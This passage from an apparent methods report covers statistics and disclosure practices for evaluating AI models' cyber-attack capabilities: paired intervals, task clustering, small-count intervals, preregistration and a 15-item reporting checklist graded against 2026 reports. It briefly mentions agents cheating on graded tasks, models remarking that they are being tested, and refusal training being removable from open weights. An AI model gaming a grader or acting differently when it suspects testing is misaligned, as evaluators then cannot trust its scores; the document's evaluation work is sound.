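Solving these gives V ≈ 0.159 and W ≈ 0.089. B's score on these 60 tasks has a standard error of √(0.089/300), or 1.7 points. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error that is too large for this score but too small for estimating how B would do on similar tasks.

Suppose A's task averages also have a standard deviation of 0.42. If the evaluator treats the two scores as though they came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of B's 15-point lead is 0.42 × √(2/60), or 7.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 30 points, so the lead is borderline statistically significant.

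A paired comparison is far more precise. Both models attempted the same tasks, and a task that is hard for A is usually hard for B, so the evaluator can subtract A's average from B's on each task and cancel much of the variation in difficulty. Miller gives the standard error as:

SE(B − A) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2*r* × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here *r* is the correlation between the models' task averages. At *r* = 0.8, the standard error falls to 3.4 points, and the interval runs from about 8 to 22 points. At *r* = 0.5, the standard error would be 5.4 points, still small enough to show that B leads.

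The paired comparison shows a clear lead for B, but readers who see only the two separate scores can mistake the result for a tie because the scores' intervals overlap (29–51% for A and 44–66% for B).

### More tasks or more runs

With the values of V and W above, the evaluator can predict the precision of other designs.

| Tasks × runs per task | Runs per model | Standard error of B's score | Standard error of B's lead |
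|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 1 | 60 | 6.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 60 × 5 | 300 | 5.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 60 × 20 | 1,200 | 5.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 120 × 5 | 600 | 3.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 2.9 points | 2.6 points |

Going from 5 to 20 runs per task barely improves the estimate of B's score, because most of the error comes from the choice of tasks. It improves the estimate of the lead more, because pairing removes much of the variation between tasks. But with 60 tasks, no number of runs can bring the standard error of the lead below about 2.5 points.

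A fixed number of runs is best spread over as many tasks as possible, but security tasks take a lot of work to build. At $10 per run, going from 5 to 20 runs would cost about $18,000. Adding 60 tasks would cost $6,000 in runs and take 300 to 1,440 person-hours to build.

The number of tasks needed to detect a lead of size δ, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × *v* / δ²

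Here *v* is the variance of the task-by-task differences, about 0.071 with five runs per model. Detecting a 10-point lead takes about 56 tasks, so 60 are just enough, but detecting a 5-point lead takes about 222. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. That is reasonable for quizzes, but 1,000 exploitation tasks that take 5 to 24 person-hours each would require 5,000 to 24,000 person-hours, so most evaluators will be able to detect only larger differences.

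These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths problems in two ways. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points. When ten templates supplied ten variants each, it was 9.2. The variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

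Here *m* is the number of tasks per source, and ρ measures how similar results are within a source, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. ρ was about 0.74 for variants of one maths template but about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Honarvar and colleagues used 24 versions of each of 16 puzzles, or 384 tasks in total. If the versions of each puzzle were as alike as the maths variants, the 384 tasks would provide only as much information as 21 independent ones.

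Clustered standard errors widen the interval to account for similarity among tasks from the same source. Miller found that on one reading test they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But such corrections need many sources. Qiu found that with ten templates, 95% intervals made by resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from earlier tests worked better for one-try scores. The hypothetical study largely avoids the problem by taking at most one flaw from each software project.

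### Small counts

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested these intervals on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The method also fails when a model succeeds in every run or in none, because the standard error is then zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the model's success rate.

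Cyber ranges produce exactly such small counts. On The Last Ones, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for single success rates, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* = 1.96. The formula gives a range of 11–60% for the first version and 31–83% for the newer one. If both versions were equally good, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p-value ≈ 0.37), so the difference isn't statistically significant.

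The newer version may still be better. A Bayesian analysis that initially treats every success rate as equally likely puts the probability at about 90%. Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, while the Bayesian figure depends on its starting assumption. A developer could reasonably prepare stronger safeguards based on that probability, but an evaluator shouldn't announce an improvement on this evidence. Distinguishing true rates of 30% and 60% with 80% power would take about 40 runs per version.

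GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for its success rate has a lower bound of about 74%, because a model with that true rate would have only about a 2.5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Twelve runs are therefore enough to conclude that the model usually succeeds on this network, but not that it nearly always does.

All these intervals apply only to further runs on the same network. Twelve runs on Zero Energy sample just one network, and a thousand more would measure the success rate there precisely without showing how much success varies between networks. If that variation had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a result from one network would have a standard error of at least 30 points as an estimate of the average across networks. Testing nine networks would reduce that minimum to 10 points. A claim about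 company networks in general therefore needs several independently designed ranges, even if each gets only a few runs.

### One try, any try, every try

A solve rate is the chance of success in one try. If a task's solve rate is *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of succeeding in at least one of *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of succeeding in all *k* is *p*^*k*.

B solves some tasks nearly always and others almost never, so the evaluator has to apply the formulas to each task and then average the results. Applying them to B's overall rate of 55% would suggest that B succeeds at least once in five tries 98% of the time and in all five tries 5% of the time. The true figures are much closer together. With the variation between tasks assumed above, they would be roughly as follows.

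| | One try | Any of five tries | All five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 57% | 24% |
| B | 55% | 73% | 36% |

When an attacker can retry cheaply, the relevant measure is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, with *k* set by the attacker's budget. Five tries at $10 each cost only $50. The success rate of a single try is more relevant when a failed attempt would alert the target.

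A defender who lets an agent patch software or watch a network unattended needs it to succeed in all *k* tries, because one miss may let an intruder in. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service, and found that models often failed to repeat their successes. Over two years, accuracy had improved greatly but reliability only slightly. Neither benchmark covers security, but models are probably inconsistent on security tasks too.

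Any-of-*k* success (at least one success in *k* tries) is the better measure of dangerous capabilities for a release decision, with *k* set to the largest number of tries the attackers in the threat model could make. The developer should also test whether safeguards hold in all *k* tries, since an attacker needs them to fail only once.

### Hierarchical models

Five runs per task can't directly show what would happen in 20 tries. If B failed a task five times, its true success rate might be 0% or 10%, a difference that matters greatly to a persistent attacker. A hierarchical model estimates the success rates of all the tasks together, assuming that they come from a common distribution whose shape is fitted to the data. This moves the estimates for individual tasks towards the average. With the spread assumed here, the estimated success rate is about 95% for a task that B solved five times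 out of five, and about 6% for one it failed five times.

On that basis, B would solve about 82% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries. But if every task it failed five times is impossible for it, the figure stays at 73%, and it is hard to tell from the data which case is true. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) allows a more flexible distribution and reports that its estimates from five trials per task tracked a reference based on 80. Even so, when safety depends on the answer, evaluators should check a few of the failed tasks with many more runs.

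Keller and colleagues recommend considering a related method, the generalized linear mixed model. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which predicts success from the difference between a system's skill and a task's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. Evaluators can add terms for scaffolds, types of software or individual experts. Terms for experts are useful in the human baseline, where experts attempt different tasks. They let the model distinguish a weak expert from one who was given harder tasks, but only if enough experts have tasks in common.

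According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, such statistical models gave similar scores to simple averages but narrower intervals in tests of 22 language models, provided the assumptions fitted the data. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies, but their answers to each table question were more consistent. An attacker would gain more from retrying the fallacy questions. A simple paired average is still the better main result for A and B, because readers can check its assumptions more easily.

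### Many comparisons and a plan fixed in advance

The 60 tasks fall into 12 combinations of software type and difficulty. If A and B were equally good, and the evaluator tested each combination separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each result would need a *p*-value below 0.0042. This protects well against false findings, but the evaluator would miss many real ones.

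The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. The evaluator ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with 0.05 × *i*/12. The largest *p*-value at or below its threshold counts as a finding, as do all smaller ones. Suppose the five smallest are 0.001, 0.006, 0.011, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest exceed 0.05. The first three count as findings. Bonferroni would accept only the first, and an uncorrected analysis would accept all five.

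*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied this correction to its main tests and labelled the others exploratory. This division is sensible if researchers make it before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could make the correction more lenient by moving disappointing tests out of the main group.

A written analysis plan, fixed before the final runs, prevents this. For the hypothetical study, the plan could contain these rules:

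- The main result is D, B's average lead over the 60 tasks, with a paired 95% interval and cheating counted as failure.
- Each model gets exactly five valid runs per task, and the evaluator doesn't add runs because the result is close. Testing for significance after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first success, would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.
- The 12 combinations are secondary comparisons with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Any other pattern found in the data is exploratory.
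- The evaluator will conclude that B is better if the whole interval for D lies above zero, and that B has no meaningful advantage if the whole interval lies below 5 points. If neither condition holds, the result is inconclusive.

Writing down the last rule can show in advance that a study has too few tasks for its margin. If A and B were equally skilled and the measured lead were zero, a standard error of 3.4 points would give an interval from about −7 to +7. That extends past the 5-point margin, so the study would be inconclusive. An evaluator who needs to show that B is no more dangerous than A would have to build more tasks or accept a wider margin before starting the runs.

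## Reporting that lets others check the result

An evaluator could follow that plan exactly and then publish only that model A solved 40% of the tasks and model B solved 55%. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, because they couldn't tell whether both models had attempted the same tasks, calculate a paired interval or repeat the test.

### Three ways to check a result

The easiest check is to recompute the result from the data. This requires a record of every run, with the task, model, outcome, tokens used and any cheating, along with the rules for counting the runs. For A and B, that is a file of 600 rows. Readers could use it to recalculate the interval, count cheating differently or leave out a task that looks broken. Recomputing won't reveal faults that the records don't show, such as a target that kept traces of earlier attacks.

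Readers can sometimes find a problem in a report by comparing a few of its totals. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. The security company Gray Swan tested whether Beam would help with cyberattacks, using 100 scenarios that each target an attack technique. But the report gives a total of 163 distinct techniques, more than 100 such scenarios could cover. It also gives 50 scenarios for the biological test, while its breakdown by subject adds up to 150. The breakdowns may describe larger pools from which Gray Swan drew the scenarios. A list of the scenarios used would show whether they do.

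The second check is to rerun the experiment with the same model version, safeguards, scaffold, tasks and budget. A rerun can expose bad luck or a fault in the original environment, but it won't give exactly the same score. With the variation assumed for A and B, a second set of 600 runs on the same 60 tasks would give a lead within about 7 points of the original lead 95% of the time. A lead of 10 points would therefore be consistent with the original 15, while a lead of 2 would be a good reason to look for a difference between the set-ups.

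Of these checks, only testing the same claim with new tasks can show whether the original tasks were unusual. It requires a precise claim, a rule for choosing tasks and access to the models. Two independent sets of 60 tasks would usually give leads within about 9 points of each other.

OpenAI, AISI and Irregular each used different tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra was much better at attacking systems than GPT-5.6 Sol. A fault in one set of tasks can't explain all three results, so they support the ranking better than three reruns of one test would. But they don't confirm any particular success rate, and all three evaluators depended on OpenAI for the models.

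Which checks remain possible depends on what happens to the model:

| Check | Closed model, access restricted | Closed model, withdrawn | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute from the data | Anyone with the run records | Anyone with the run records | Anyone with the run records |
| Rerun the set-up | Only evaluators the developer approves | Nobody outside the developer | Anyone with the hardware, tasks and scaffold |
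| Test with new tasks | Only evaluators the developer approves | Nobody outside the developer | Anyone with the hardware |

Restricted access is common in security testing. OpenAI notes that the Astra results in its announcement come from a special access programme, Daybreak Blue, and do not describe the default product. An ordinary customer who repeated the tests might get lower scores even if both results were correct. After a model is withdrawn, researchers can still search its saved transcripts for cheating or give the same tasks to its successor, but they can't find out whether its original score was due to luck.

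### What to disclose

To make these checks possible, a security report should cover the following items.

1. Claim: the capability, the attacker it concerns, and the result that would have counted against the claim. Without that last part, almost any score can seem to support the conclusion.
2. Tasks and exclusions: the number of tasks, their source, the selection rule and every task dropped. An evaluator who drops tasks after seeing the scores can change which model wins.
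3. Model version and dates: the exact checkpoint, the host and the dates of the runs. Readers need the dates to judge whether solutions were already public.
4. Safeguards: which ones were active, and how often the model refused. Otherwise a refusal can look like a lack of skill.
5. Scaffold: its code, or at least its name and version, so that others can separate its contribution from the model's.
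6. Prompts: the full text, including hints. A hint about where the flaw is removes much of the work of finding it.
7. Tools: installed software, reference material and internet access, because an agent may fail only for lack of a tool.
8. Budgets: the limits on tokens, time and commands, and how much the agents used, which shows whether a limit cut any runs short.
9. Runs: how many there were per task, and whether the score is for one try or the best of several, since the two can differ widely.
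10. Scoring: the rule for success, the checks on the grader and the treatment of cheating.
11. Baseline: who the people were, how many took part and under what conditions, or why there were none.
12. Failed runs: how many ended in a refusal, a timeout, a broken machine or an ordinary failure, since only the last is good evidence of inability.
13. Uncertainty: an interval and the method behind it, including whether it covers the choice of tasks or only variation between runs.
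14. Deviations from the plan: what changed, when, and what the result would have been under the original plan.
15. Funding and right of review: who paid, and whether the developer could edit, delay or block publication. Developers have a fair reason to check for factual errors and confidential details, but readers need to know whether an unwelcome result could have been removed.

### How far existing standards go

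STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is the closest precedent for a security standard. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and wrote 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the test and its scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a poor test can score well if the report describes it fully.

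Almost all of this applies to security. STREAM also recommends reporting some things that security reports seldom contain, such as predictions of near-term performance, notable disagreements over the results, and the time allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. Predictions are useful because they can be publicly shown to be wrong, as AISI's were when the Astra models solved Zero Energy.

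STREAM's first version covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, and its summary checklist has no separate items for tools, token budgets, network access, the agent's starting position or active defenders. It also omits funding and the developer's right of review. A version for security experiments would need items for all of these.

The other documents overlap with STREAM but have different purposes:

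- NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models. The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still lists it as an initial public draft, so its wording may change. The guide recommends it for issues specific to agents, such as scaffolds and sandboxes.
- Appendix 3 of the EU Code of Practice's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These are the right aims, but a company that demonstrates reproducibility to a regulator hasn't necessarily given the public the means to check it.
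- The international guide itself is strongest on record-keeping. It tells evaluators to keep the full logs of the model and any model grader, together with the name of the hosting company and the exact version of the code. It also asks them to report when a model remarks that it is being tested. The interpretation of results is outside its scope.

Security evaluations don't yet seem to have their own reporting standard. The Frontier Model Forum published a security-specific document in February 2026, but its stated aim is to describe how companies set thresholds, evaluate models against them and manage the risks. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers agents, but it was designed to grade benchmarks. For now, an evaluator can start from STREAM and add the items it lacks.

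### What companies left out in 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met 8 of the 23 criteria compared, at least one partly met another 8, and none met the other 7. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the company would have abandoned its conclusion.

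Two of Reed and colleagues' case studies show how an omission can mislead readers. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. On the harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used but not how the choice might affect the comparison, so readers could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

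The three companies were among the most open at the time. Their reports had different gaps, so a company can close many of its own by copying what a competitor already publishes. These reports are from 2025 and cover chemistry and biology, so they are weak evidence about current security reports.

### Three security reports from 2026

The table grades three security tests against the 15 items. The grades for Beam and Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite are based on the companies' sections on cyber offence. The grades for Zero Energy are based on AISI's public summary and press accounts, which are what most people read. The full technical report may include items marked "No" for Zero Energy.

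| Item | Zero Energy | Beam | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Tasks and exclusions | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Model version and dates | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Safeguards | Yes | Partly | No |
| Scaffold | No | Yes | Partly |
| Prompts | Partly | No | No |
| Tools | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Budgets | Partly | Partly | No |
| Runs | Partly | No | No |
| Scoring | Yes | Yes | Partly |
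| Baseline | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Failed runs | Partly | No | Partly |
| Uncertainty | No | No | No |
| Deviations from the plan | Yes | No | No |
| Funding and right of review | Partly | Partly | Partly |

**Zero Energy.** AISI was open about what went wrong, including the router fault and the interrupted run. But the public accounts say only that all of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs failed, not how many there were. With 3 runs, Sol's true success rate could be as high as 71%, while with 12 it could be at most about 26% (exact 95% intervals). Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, but doesn't give the token limit. Without it, readers can't judge whether Sol failed because it ran out of tokens or because it couldn't solve the task.

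**Beam.** Reflection used 50 private challenges from Irregular: 14 easy, 21 medium, 14 hard and 1 expert. The agent could issue up to 1,000 commands and had to submit the exact flag to solve a challenge. Reflection also names its scaffold and says a better one could raise the scores substantially.

The main omission is the number of runs. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, but this could mean that it tried each challenge once and solved 9, or that it tried each several times and solved 9 at least once. The biology section specifies three runs per benchmark, but the cyber section gives no number. It also omits how often Beam refused, although Reflection had trained it to refuse harmful cyber requests. Anyone can download Beam and try to train the refusals away, so its score may understate what an attacker could do with it.

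*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), a self-described "system-card-style disclosure", explains in detail how the model handled particular puzzles, including where it failed, but gives few of the numbers needed to check its conclusions. It reports a 7.5% improvement over an older model on Cybench, presumably 3 more of the benchmark's 40 tasks. Even if the new model solved everything the old one did plus those three, two equally capable models that differed on three tasks would show a 3–0 split in one direction or the other about a quarter of the time.

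In cloud security tests, Krishna and colleagues found a marginal improvement, "within 10% of human baseline", but they don't describe the people behind that baseline. They define Amazon's threshold in terms of help to a "non-expert", but their conclusion is about "moderately skilled actors". The Frontier Model Forum also uses the latter wording for Amazon's policy. Help that is enough for a moderately skilled attacker may not be enough for a beginner, so the two versions could lead to different verdicts. Krishna and colleagues name outside auditors for the other two areas of risk, but none for cyber.

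None of this shows that the companies' conclusions are wrong. A weak model can fall so far below a threshold that missing details hardly matter, but they matter much more when a model is close to it.

### The case for openness and the case for secrecy

The strongest argument for openness is that developers have a motive to make their models look safe, and private tests give them the opportunity. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured evidence of heart risks from its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Honest evaluators also miss their own mistakes. AISI's own review, for example, missed the fault in Zero Energy's router. Researchers were able to repair CVE-Bench because they could inspect its scoring code. If nobody outside can inspect a test, a fault may survive for years and affect every model's score.

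The strongest argument for secrecy is that publication can't be undone. Once a task and its solution are online, later models may be trained on them, and the hundreds of hours spent building the set are partly wasted. OpenAI built its set of 20 newer browser flaws because it worried about contamination of a public benchmark. Publishing the transcript of a successful attack on a real product is worse, because the transcript amounts to a working exploit with instructions. A well-tuned scaffold can also save attackers weeks of elicitation. The harm from one such release could outweigh the benefit of letting researchers confirm a score.

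Both arguments are sound, but they mostly apply to different items. Tasks, transcripts, scaffolds and some prompts can be dangerous to publish, but the number of runs, the token limit and a confidence interval would barely help an attacker. Detailed success rates might show criminals which model to use, though the headline result usually shows this already. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason for not reporting the number of runs and the uncertainty, and these omissions are among the most serious in the table.

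### Partial disclosure

Reed and colleagues suggest that publishing a single example task preserves many of the benefits of keeping a benchmark private. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning. A hand-picked example can make a test look better than it is, so the evaluator should draw one at random from each level of difficulty and remove these from future tests. Examples help readers judge whether a test is relevant, but not whether its scores are right.

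Reflection tested Beam on private challenges supplied by a third party, Irregular. Their privacy makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out, as Reflection says it does. Irregular also ran its own evaluation of Beam, in which average success rates on individual skills ranged from 43% to 60% and the model completed none of the longer scenarios. This supports Reflection's modest view of the model. But Irregular supplied the challenges for both tests, so a fault in them could have affected both. A test by another supplier would have been a more independent check.

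**Outside reruns** are the best way to check whether an evaluator tested a restricted model properly. An institute that receives the tasks, the scaffold and model access can repeat all or part of the study without publishing anything dangerous. Repeating 15 of the 60 tasks for A and B would take 150 runs and cost about $1,500. That would reveal only large errors, because chance alone could move the lead on those tasks by up to about 13 points. Repeating all 60 would reduce this to 7 points and still cost much less than building the tasks. A rerun is a weaker check if the developer chooses who does it or can stop them from publishing.

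An evaluator can publish the test tasks once software makers have fixed the flaws they use and the tasks are no longer needed for testing. By then the developer may have withdrawn the model, in which case readers can inspect the tasks but not rerun the test. If the evaluator publishes a cryptographic hash of the task files with the original report, readers can later check that the files are the same. The hash is a short string computed from the files, and it would no longer match if anyone altered them.

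A transcript with commands and exploit code removed can still show the order of steps, how long each took and where the agent got stuck. But evidence of cheating is often in the removed commands. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including that party's statement in the report. The third party doesn't need to read every transcript. If the evaluator has misjudged 5% of 600 runs, a random sample of 60 full transcripts has about a 96% chance of including at least one misjudged run. The reader might still miss the error, particularly if the agent had remembered a solution instead of working it out.

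These measures work best together. Run records and settings can be public from the start, while a third party reads full transcripts and reruns the test. The tasks can be made public later.

### The disclosure list for models A and B

The security flaws used in the hypothetical study are already public and have fixes, so publishing the tasks is less risky than it would be for unknown flaws. Contamination is still a problem, and many owners won't have installed the fixes, so the evaluator should hold back the reference exploits for longer than the tasks. The completed list below uses the version of the study in which B leads by 15 points.

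| Item | Entry | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | B exploits known flaws in self-contained systems more often than A, with this scaffold and budget | At once |
| Tasks and exclusions | 60 tasks, five from each of 12 combinations; abandoned candidates listed with reasons | Rules and four samples at once, the rest after retirement |
| Model version and dates | Exact checkpoints of A and B; first and last day of runs | At once |
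| Safeguards | Variants without refusal training, filters off; remaining refusals counted | At once |
| Scaffold | Same frozen version for both models | Name and version at once, code to a third party |
| Prompts | Same instructions for both, without tips | At once, except for task details |
| Tools | Linux with security tools; frozen copy of approved sites | At once |
| Budgets | 50 million tokens per run; actual use recorded | At once |
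| Runs | Five per task and model, 600 in all, in random order | Record of each run at once |
| Scoring | New random string for each run; cheating counts as failure | At once |
| Baseline | 84 attempts by professionals without AI | At once, without names |
| Failed runs | Counts by cause for each model, including repeated runs | Counts at once, transcripts to a third party |
| Uncertainty | B leads by 15 points; paired 95% interval from 8 to 22 | At once |
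| Deviations from the plan | Each change, its date and its effect on the lead | At once |
| Funding and right of review | Named funder; developer may correct facts and flag secrets but can't block publication | At once |

The third party should rerun the test before the report comes out, while the developer still provides the variants without refusal training. If the third party waits until readers raise doubts, those variants may no longer be available, leaving it with only the records of the original 600 runs.
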